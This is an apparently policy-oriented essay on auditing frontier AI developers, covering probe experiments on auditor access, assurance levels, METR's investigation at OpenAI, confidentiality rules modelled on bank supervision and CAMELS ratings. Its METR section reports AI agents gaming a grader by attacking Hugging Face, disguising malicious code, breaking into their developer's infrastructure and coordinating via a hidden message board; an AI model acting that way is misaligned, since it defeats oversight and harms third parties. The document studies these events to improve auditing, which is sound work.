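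The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer an audit question about another model. They varied the probe's access to the model, its data and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. It then received the numerical scores behind that output, followed by the activity in the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They trained probes with each combination of resources and drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. Where a line runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

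The first task was to measure unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small models, each of which sorted cases into two classes, and asked the probe to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for case x, A marks the group and E means the average. If a model approved 70 per cent of loan applicants in one group and 55 per cent in the other, the gap would be 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

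The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor asks how a model responds to one case, and the developer returns the model's response to a different case. Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by choosing a similar case that the model had classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random fraudulent response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

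With only the model's final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the numerical scores behind the answers added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Full access brought the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe also had access to the model's internals.

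For the third task, the researchers used a probe to judge whether replies from four openly available language models, with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters, were lies. They instructed the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

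The value of access also varied by model. Using text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gave auditors just enough access for Gemma might give them too little for Mistral.

These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data. With the most data and full access, the probe averaged 0.99 on the kind it was trained on and 0.67 on the others. For lies in which a model changed its usual answer under pressure, the scores on two models fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access and more data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a new model would probably encounter unfamiliar kinds of lies, so she should expect a score below 0.98.

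Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a combination of access, data and computing power for each type of audit. That is sensible, but their estimates of how much of one can replace another are far from ready to write into law. The models in the fairness and cheating experiments took only five numbers as input. The researchers already knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. Their contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor could not tell which of her 64 runs was best. On the other hand, better methods might get more out of the same access. The experiments also covered only models, not documents or interviews.

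The cheating experiment still has a practical lesson for negotiations. A developer that refuses to show a model's internals might offer a million free queries instead. These would be very useful for a fairness audit but would do little to help an auditor check whether the developer was sending her genuine answers.

### The four assurance levels

People who rely on an audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors should have more access at higher levels.

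An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on information from the developer, and its conclusions mostly concern a particular system. In January, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. SecureBio's four working days with Astra probably fall at or below this level. An auditor at this level might conclude that a model refused a set of dangerous requests, but would have to assume that the developer supplied the version it planned to sell.

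An AAL-2 audit uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI seems close to this level in depth, though the team will concentrate on whether models might subvert their developers. A full AAL-2 audit would also have to cover risks such as the theft of model weights, and might take a team of six considerably longer.

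At AAL-3 the auditor would make even fewer assumptions and assess all relevant systems, internal processes and risks. If a developer said it had only one copy of its weights, for instance, the auditor would want to search for others. Brundage and colleagues think neither the technology nor the companies are ready for this yet, and they recommend pilots.

AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out any deception by the developer that could affect her conclusions. She would need to know that the logs were genuine, that no undisclosed data centre existed and that the model she tested was the one the staff used. A visit of fixed length would hardly be enough, because a dishonest developer could wait for her to leave. Current methods cannot provide this level of assurance.

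The levels would discourage developers from presenting a week of model testing as a thorough inspection. But customers could mistake AAL-2 for a mark of good behaviour, even though a developer could undergo an AAL-2 audit and fail it badly. A single number also can't show that an audit examined some areas more deeply than others. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, examined the agents' reasoning closely but very little of the rest of OpenAI.

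### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

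OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from a software cache that the agents had turned into a message board. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

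The second and third visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the larger set included the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE" referred to an agent, rather than a stage of the agents' project as they had thought.

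METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming, and the extra visits support this, but a less cooperative company could have ended access after the first two days. Auditors need the right to return and to choose their own samples.

The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from its systems on their own. Their agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR therefore could not establish how training had produced this behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent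 root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of the training runs that might have caused the misconduct, could take weeks or months.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. When an attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of the analysis agents lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

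An auditor could check such work with another company's model, but this would send OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's premises would avoid that problem, although the model might be less capable.

### What staff may tell an auditor

Some of METR's understanding came from conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and such conversations soon became riskier. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluation group, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact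 for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, but reports no established link between that role and his dismissal.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected that the researchers had passed design secrets to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later.

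OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke clear policies and that it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. It said that using Signal for such conversations was not approved, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them. In a 9 October statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They added that many OpenAI employees already worked productively with outside safety groups.

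The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

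Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and some of the messages that might settle the matter may no longer exist. In their open letter, the three said that the way OpenAI publicised the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three have a stake in the dispute, but the fear is easy to believe, since an engineer who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible.

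Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic's list of forbidden subjects is a start, since employees can check it before they speak. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A law could go further and forbid developers from punishing employees who answer an authorised auditor truthfully through an approved channel, while still letting them dismiss someone who gave the same information to a journalist.

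The rules would also have to cover model architecture. The three researchers worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but Anthropic's staff are not allowed to discuss architecture with METR. An auditor could observe that a new model wrote less reasoning than the last one, but would have trouble finding out whether the architecture was the cause and whether the next model would write even less. A developer with a legitimate reason to keep its architecture secret could let one or two auditors study it on the developer's premises.

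### Protecting what the auditor sees

Developers have reason to be careful about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary query access to extract training data or work out characteristics of a hidden model. An auditor with employee-level access could do far more damage, even by accident, and might later take a job with a competitor.

OpenAI imposed strict precautions in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still found flaws, which suggests that the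 access was good enough to be useful. But an employee might not criticise her manager while an escort is listening, and an auditor who cannot use her own computer might lack her usual tools.

A reading room, where auditors can consult documents but not copy them, would suit board papers and security plans. METR needed huge amounts of computing power to analyse the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, so for those the developer would have to provide secure machines on which auditors could install and run their own software.

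Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team would then have to trust their colleagues' judgement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. METR's investigators could go back to the transcripts when a summary looked wrong, but an auditor who received only the summary might never discover that it left out the most important evidence.

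Security clearances would help exclude spies and people with suspicious debts, but the checks can take months, and American clearances generally go only to citizens. Evaluators are already scarce, and requiring all of them to hold clearances could exclude many of the best. It would make more sense to require clearances for access to model weights and detailed security plans than for interviews about how a company approved a release.

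Audit firms could also assign separate teams to rival developers. This would stop an engineer from carrying one company's methods to another, but it would hide weaknesses the companies share. A senior auditor could compare the teams' findings after removing the design details.

Access logs can deter leaks by recording every file an auditor opens. But a developer that reads the logs can also see what she is investigating. If she opened one engineer's permission records on Monday, his manager could prepare him for an interview on Tuesday. An outside custodian could hold the log instead and release the relevant entries only when the developer had evidence of a leak.

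## Deciding what stays confidential and what is published

After an auditor has read a developer's logs, board papers and security plans, somebody must decide which findings to publish. In American banking, all such findings usually stay confidential.

### The bank rule

Bank supervisors call this protected material confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers anything the Fed creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or punishing a bank, and anything derived from it. This includes examination reports, letters to the bank, and even a single sentence in a board paper if it would reveal what the examiners thought. A bank's ordinary business records remain its own, but any copy an examiner takes becomes confidential. The definition excludes final enforcement orders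 that the law requires the Fed to publish.

The Fed owns the confidential information even when the bank holds it. The bank may show it to its directors, staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors when its business requires, and to other contractors who agree in writing to protect it. Most other people who want it must show a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for secrecy. A customer suing the bank would have to explain why he could not get equivalent evidence elsewhere, and promise to seek a court order keeping the information confidential. If he subpoenaed a bank employee, she would have to appear and decline to answer, unless the Fed gave permission or a federal court overruled its objections.

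The confidentiality rule binds banks as well as examiners, so a bank cannot advertise a favourable report. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could quote the most favourable sentences from its audit and keep the rest private.

Breaking the rule can be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* forbids examiners to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans, with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. A broader law, in the U.S. Code's *Public money, property or records*, sets a maximum of ten years for passing on government records without authority. The OCC's current rules suggest that this broader law could apply to anyone who leaks supervisory information. But the OCC (2026) says that recent court decisions cast doubt on when prosecutors would use the law, and that the agency would refer a leak to them only in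 extraordinary circumstances.

### Showing an auditor what the lawyers wrote

A company can usually withhold its lawyers' confidential advice from opponents in court, but it normally loses this privilege if it shows the advice to an outsider. Most courts apply the same principle when the outsider is the government, according to the law firm K&L Gates.

Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that an exception Congress made for banks spares them from choosing between obeying their regulators and keeping their privilege. If a bank's lawyers write a frank memo about fees that may have been illegal, the bank can give the memo to its examiner and still withhold it from customers who sue over the fees. The examiner's agency can also share the memo with other federal agencies without ending the privilege. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With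 It?* adds that bank regulators can interview a bank's own lawyers in full, which investigators from other agencies typically cannot do.

AI developers have no comparable protection. In a 2012 decision that K&L Gates cites, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, held that disclosure to the government waives privilege towards everyone. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to keep its privilege by arguing that it had no choice about showing papers to a Defense Department audit agency. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* recounts that the court in that case called the disclosure voluntary because the university had chosen to become a defence contractor. A developer that accepted audits in order to sell to the government might lose for the same reason.

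Anthropic's decision to keep privileged material from METR is therefore understandable. But after an accident, the company's lawyers may write the best account of what went wrong, and an auditor who cannot read it may have to repeat much of the lawyers' work. Congress could extend the banks' exception to an AI supervisor. If private auditors were to do the examining, Congress would have to name them too, because the existing exception covers only disclosures to public authorities.

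### What secrecy buys and what it hides

The strongest argument for keeping bank examiners' findings secret is that publishing a criticism can make the underlying problem much worse. If an examiner wrote that a bank might struggle to raise cash in a crisis, and the letter became public, depositors might withdraw so much within days that the bank failed. The OCC warns of such runs, and also argues that secrecy makes examiners and bankers more candid. Examiners might soften their criticism if they feared starting a run, and bankers would volunteer less if their answers could become public.

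These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because outsiders cannot listen to the conversations. Secrecy doesn't prevent every run. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors fled in 2023 without reading its examiners' findings. If they had known about the findings earlier, they might have fled sooner, but the bank might also have fixed its problems sooner to keep them.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether supervisors are doing their job. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* gives totals for the problems the Fed has told banks to correct. At the end of 2025, 121 were outstanding at the eight largest American banking groups and 1,007 at community banks. In February 2026 the Fed began to review its outstanding findings against revised standards, and it has closed or downgraded some that did not meet them. The Fed says this lets examiners concentrate on serious financial risks.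 It may be right, but readers who see the totals fall cannot tell how much of the drop comes from safer banks and how much from more lenient supervisors.

Publishing totals would work even less well for AI. A total of 1,007 findings across more than 3,000 community banks reveals little about any one bank, but if there were only three frontier developers, each could subtract its own findings from the total and learn how many the other two had combined.

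### The proposals to loosen the bank rule

Two federal banking agencies proposed in 2026 to let banks share more confidential supervisory information. The FDIC's board approved its proposal in June, and the OCC followed in August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) says the main change is that banks would no longer need case-by-case approval to share this information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners. The ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, notes that the FDIC's proposal also covers sharing related to hiring a senior executive.

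The OCC would attach conditions. For example, a bank could show the information to only one candidate at a time for each executive job, and a service provider would have to be an American company with a confidentiality agreement. According to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*, trade associations and nonprofits could also receive anonymised information for some purposes. The OCC would stop mentioning criminal penalties in its rules, because it thinks the threat discourages banks from making lawful disclosures.

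Banks and their suppliers had asked for changes like these. In January the ICBA and a group of financial technology companies complained in the American Fintech Council's *AFC and IBCA Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information Reform* (2026) that a company running part of a bank's systems may have to help fix a problem without reading what the examiners wrote about it. The supplier has to rely on the bank's paraphrase, which it may misunderstand. An AI developer could face the same problem if an auditor found a fault in software that a cloud company ran for it. An AI rule should therefore let the developer show the relevant passage to whoever has to fix the fault.

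The proposals would do much less for the public. The letter states that it is not meant to widen public access. The OCC does say that its current rules hinder accountability, and it would normally release records on request once they were 25 years old. It reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer apply. Under the same rule, an AI audit from 2026 would normally become available in 2051, too late to be much help in deciding whether to trust the developer.

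### Which reasons hold for AI developers

Unlike banks, AI developers have no depositors who may lose money if they are the last to withdraw it. If a thousand customers cancel their subscriptions, the rest have no particular reason to rush to do the same. A harsh audit could still hurt a developer that needs new investment to pay for computing power, but the company would probably have weeks to answer the criticism, and prospective investors have a good claim to hear it.

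The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is stronger, at least while developers can choose whether to invite auditors. METR and Redwood Research admitted that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. A government examiner would not need an invitation, but engineers might still tell her less if they expected her to publish their words. She could keep her interview notes confidential and publish only her conclusions.

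Trade secrets deserve protection too, but they can overlap with facts the public needs. An auditor could report that a new model wrote down 40 per cent less of its reasoning than its predecessor without revealing how the developer trained it.

The best reason to keep audit findings secret is that some contain dangerous technical details. Most banks have a weaker case for secrecy. A leaked report on a bank mainly hurts the bank and the people who do business with it, but leaked instructions for getting a model to design a toxin could help someone kill people who have never used the model.

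The reasons for confidentiality last for different lengths of time. A security flaw needs to stay secret until the developer repairs it, a training method perhaps until competitors discover it themselves, and instructions for making a toxin indefinitely. The OCC calls its current confidentiality rule "one-size-fits-all", and copying it for AI would keep many findings secret long after the reason for secrecy had gone.

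### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in endorsing editorial independence for outside evaluators. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that, in negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

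The companies worried that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. New evaluators may well misunderstand a company's systems, but Anthropic could correct their mistakes by commenting. It would need the right to approve reports only to block something the evaluators still wanted to publish after hearing its comments.

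OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. This is more reasonable, provided "confidential" has a fixed meaning. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, it can remove almost anything.

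The Hugging Face report shows how hard it is for readers to judge such changes. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. This is probably true, given their good record of criticising developers. But a change of emphasis can make an alarming fact less prominent without removing it, and readers cannot compare the two versions to check.

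More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests a compromise in which an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide whether to withhold material that could enable harm. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

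This would be a clear improvement, but a developer could delay publication by disputing every paragraph. The Federal Reserve's procedure for public records requests limits this kind of delay. When someone requests documents that a company considers trade secrets, the company has at most ten working days to object in writing and explain what harm disclosure would cause. If the Fed rejects the objection, it gives its reasons and waits another ten working days before releasing the documents, so that the company has time to sue. An AI reviewer could follow the same timetable.

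### One finding under four publication rules

Suppose the auditor who found that four permissions to copy a developer's weights had lasted too long also found the cause. The software for cancelling permissions missed anyone who had recently changed teams, and the developer needs three weeks to fix it. The auditor's full report names the engineer who held the longest permission and describes the secret training method he was working on.

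A government could require an auditor to publish nothing, a pass-or-fail result, a redacted report, or the full report after 90 days. The table shows what each group would learn.

| Rule | Customers | Investors | Rivals | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Pass or fail | The developer failed on security, but not how badly | There is a problem of unknown cost | They have an advantage to mention to customers | There is a weakness worth looking for |
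| Redacted report | Some permissions lasted too long, but there is no sign of theft | How serious the lapse was and when the repair is due | They should check their own permissions | Old permissions may still work, but not whose or why |
| Full report after 90 days | The whole story, three months late | The whole story, too late for anyone who has just invested | The exact fault and the secret training method | How a repaired fault worked, which may help against another developer |

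An audit might find that some of a developer's permissions did not expire on time. Publishing nothing about this is tolerable if a supervisor receives the report and can order the developer to fix the problem. If the only reader is the developer that paid for the audit, the fix depends on its goodwill, and customers could not distinguish it from a developer whose permissions all expired on time.

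A pass or fail is too coarse a result to publish. If any breach meant failure, most developers would probably fail and customers would start to ignore the results. If the auditor could overlook minor breaches, the developer would press her to classify its breach as minor. She might give in, knowing that a fail would alarm customers and encourage attackers without telling anyone that the model weights were apparently still safe.

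A redacted report could say: "Four of the 60 permissions we sampled exceeded the 24-hour limit, one of them by 19 days. The holder of that permission opened the weights twice after it should have expired. We found no evidence that anyone removed the weights. We are withholding the cause until the developer fixes it." Customers could judge how serious the breach was, and attackers would get only a hint of the cause. But if the developer controlled the redactions, it might also remove any mention of the 19 days and the two later uses, which would make the breach look like a clerical error.

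The full report would be more useful to other researchers, who could check whether the auditor had been too lenient. The 90 days should run from the day the auditor delivers the report, because if they ran from the repair, a developer could delay publication by delaying the repair. If the fault were still open on the 90th day, the reviewer could hold back the passage describing it and release the rest. The published version should never name the engineer, and it should leave out the training method for as long as the method remained genuinely secret.

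The best arrangement would combine the last two rules. The supervisor would get the complete report at once, and the public would get a redacted version within about a month and the rest as the reasons for withholding it expired. Other developers should learn sooner of any fault they might share. When the Federal Reserve examines the same subject at several banks, it gives the participating banks the results in confidence. An AI supervisor could tell every developer, on the day it received the report, to check what happens to permissions when an engineer changes teams. There are so few developers that they might guess which one had the fault, but they could close the same gap before an attacker found it.

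## Rating a developer

An audit may produce dozens of findings, from a few computer permissions that lasted too long to a board that never discussed a warning. Someone then has to decide how worrying the company is as a whole. American bank examiners do this with a system called CAMELS, which grades each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

### How CAMELS works

The name CAMELS comes from the initials of the six components that examiners grade. The first is capital, and the second is asset quality, which mostly means how likely borrowers are to repay the bank's loans. Management covers the work of directors and executives. Earnings are the bank's profits, and liquidity is its ability to find cash when customers want it. Sensitivity to market risk, which regulators added in 1996, is how much a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt the bank.

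After grading the components, the examiner chooses, rather than calculates, a single composite rating for the whole bank. According to the regulators' notice in the Federal Register (2026), she may give some components more weight than others, but the composite should generally stay close to the component ratings. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should generally have none worse than 4. A bank with five 2s and a 4 would therefore normally get a 3, even though its components average 2.3.

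A bank with a 1 or 2 can expect little more than informal advice from its supervisors. A 3 brings closer supervision and perhaps an enforcement action. A 4 means failure is a distinct possibility and usually leads to formal enforcement. A bank with a 5 will probably fail and needs immediate outside help to survive. Good grades also help a bank qualify as "well managed", which can let it expand into some new activities without asking permission. Examiners give the grades to the bank's directors and senior managers in confidence.

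Most banks get good ratings. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that between 2000 and 2023 American banks had a rating of 1 about 32 per cent of the time, a 2 about 57 per cent, and a 4 or 5 only 3 per cent.

### The 2026 revision

In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which bank regulators agree on common standards, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Bankers had complained that the management grade carried too much weight. The regulators studied ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management seemed to influence composite ratings more than any other component did, particularly in recent years.

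Examiners currently give management "special consideration" when they choose the composite rating, but the proposal would end this. They could generally give management a 3 or worse only if poor risk management had created "material financial risk", although unreliable accounts, a failure to safeguard assets or serious lawbreaking could also justify a poor grade. They would no longer grade managers on how they responded to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

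Suppose a profitable bank with plenty of capital never checks the model it uses to predict losses. An examiner using the old system might give its management a 3 for that alone. Under the proposal, she would generally have to show that the omission put the bank's finances at material risk. FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the aim was to shift attention from a bank's process for managing risks to the risks themselves, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026).

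Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that regulators will miss clear signs of future trouble if they pay less attention to management. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports complaints from banks, credit unions and supervisors that the term "material financial risk" was ambiguous. State regulators wanted the ratings to keep covering how banks manage technology and cyber risks, according to GoWest's *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years*. In the federal notice, the regulators concede that managers might neglect practices that no longer affect their grades, but they expect the cost to be modest.

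On 4 December, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final version that keeps the basic structure of CAMELS and the emphasis on material risks. It is only a recommendation, which each agency still has to adopt. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until it adopts a change.

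The revision would be a poor guide for rating AI developers. A bank examiner who ignores a bad procedure can still look for its effects in the figures for capital, loans and profits. An AI examiner has no comparable figures, so if she had to wait for measurable danger before giving a poor grade, a developer might keep its rating of 2 until an agent had escaped. She should also continue to grade how a developer responds to criticism, because a company that has ignored earlier findings will probably ignore new ones.

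### What examiners add to public data

There would be little point in sending examiners to a bank if anyone could work out its grade from its accounts. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that is possible, using 25,245 examinations from 2005 to 2023 of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. The Federal Reserve gives these companies a composite rating from 1 to 5 under a system separate from CAMELS. The rating covers risk management, financial condition and the effect of subsidiaries that do not take deposits.

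The researchers predicted each composite rating from the company's previous rating and five financial measures, including its size, equity and profitability. They rounded the prediction to a whole number and subtracted it from the examiner's grade. For example, if the model predicted 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the examiner gave a 3, the difference was one grade.

The models explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings, so examiners mostly gave the grades you would predict from the data. But the data included the previous rating, which is confidential and reflects whatever the last examiner found. An outsider with only public information would probably have predicted the ratings less accurately.

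The average difference between the real and predicted grades was 0.219, equivalent to one grade in about 22 of every 100 examinations. Examiners departed further from the prediction when they had better access to private information. The average difference was 0.027 larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones. Examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank gave grades 0.033 closer to the prediction than those within 25 miles. The difference was 0.042 smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders already know a lot.

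These effects are small. The on-site effect is fewer than three extra one-grade differences per 100 examinations, and it weakened when the researchers compared different examiners of the same bank. The effect of distance was more robust.

An examiner who knows the managers well may learn their secrets or come to believe their excuses, so a grade that departs from the prediction may be more accurate or less. Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that examiners were using real information, partly because the departures predicted what banks did next. A grade one notch tougher than expected reduced a company's assets by 5.9 per cent and raised its capital ratios. This is good evidence that banks take grades seriously, but they might have responded the same way to a mistaken grade. Unexpectedly lenient grades preceded a rise of 0.1 percentage points in bad loans, which averaged 1.3 per cent. If those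 examiners had discovered good news that was missing from the accounts, bad loans should have fallen.

The grade also depended on who gave it. An examiner who graded other banks one notch more harshly than predicted graded the next bank about a quarter of a notch more harshly. Examiners were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis, when their grades averaged 0.28 better than predicted, and toughest in 2014, after Congress tightened the law. They had become lenient again before the failures of 2023.

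### How well grades predict failure

Correia and colleagues asked whether a poor CAMELS grade means that a bank is about to fail. They used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. The records covered about 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed.

Banks that failed had an average composite grade of 4.5 in the year before failure, and 70 per cent of their grades were 5s. When a bank that failed within a year was compared with one that did not, the failed bank had the worse grade about 96 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half right. A bank with a 4 had a 6 per cent chance of failing within three years, and a bank with a 5 had a 30 per cent chance.

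Even accurate grades produce many false alarms when failures are rare. The researchers could use the grades to identify close to 90 per cent of the banks that failed within a year if they accepted false alarms at around 5 per cent of the others. At those rates, if 30 of 5,000 banks were about to fail, the grades would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 250.

The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling, because supervisors usually decide when to close a bank and may close one after rating it 5.

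The grades were much less useful for predicting failure years ahead, and simple financial measures did better over those longer periods. In the five years before they failed, banks were graded 1 or 2 just over half the time. Silicon Valley Bank had a 2. An AI supervisor most needs the earlier warning, because she could not undo a theft of weights.

Neither study can show that examiners would be good at grading AI developers. Both concern threats to a bank's own finances, whereas a developer could be financially sound while its agents attack hospitals. Beyhaghi and colleagues could identify unusual grades because banks publish standard accounts, and Correia and colleagues could check the grades against hundreds of failures. A supervisor of AI developers would have no standard accounts or large record of failures to use in this way. The studies suggest some precautions, such as letting examiners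 visit in person and checking whether some of them are habitually stricter than others.

### Components for an AI rating

An AI rating should grade the conduct that might prevent a disaster. Five components would cover most of it: security, capability testing, containing agents during training, incident reporting and governance. A developer's finances also matter, since a company running out of money may rush a release, but the examiner could consider them under governance.

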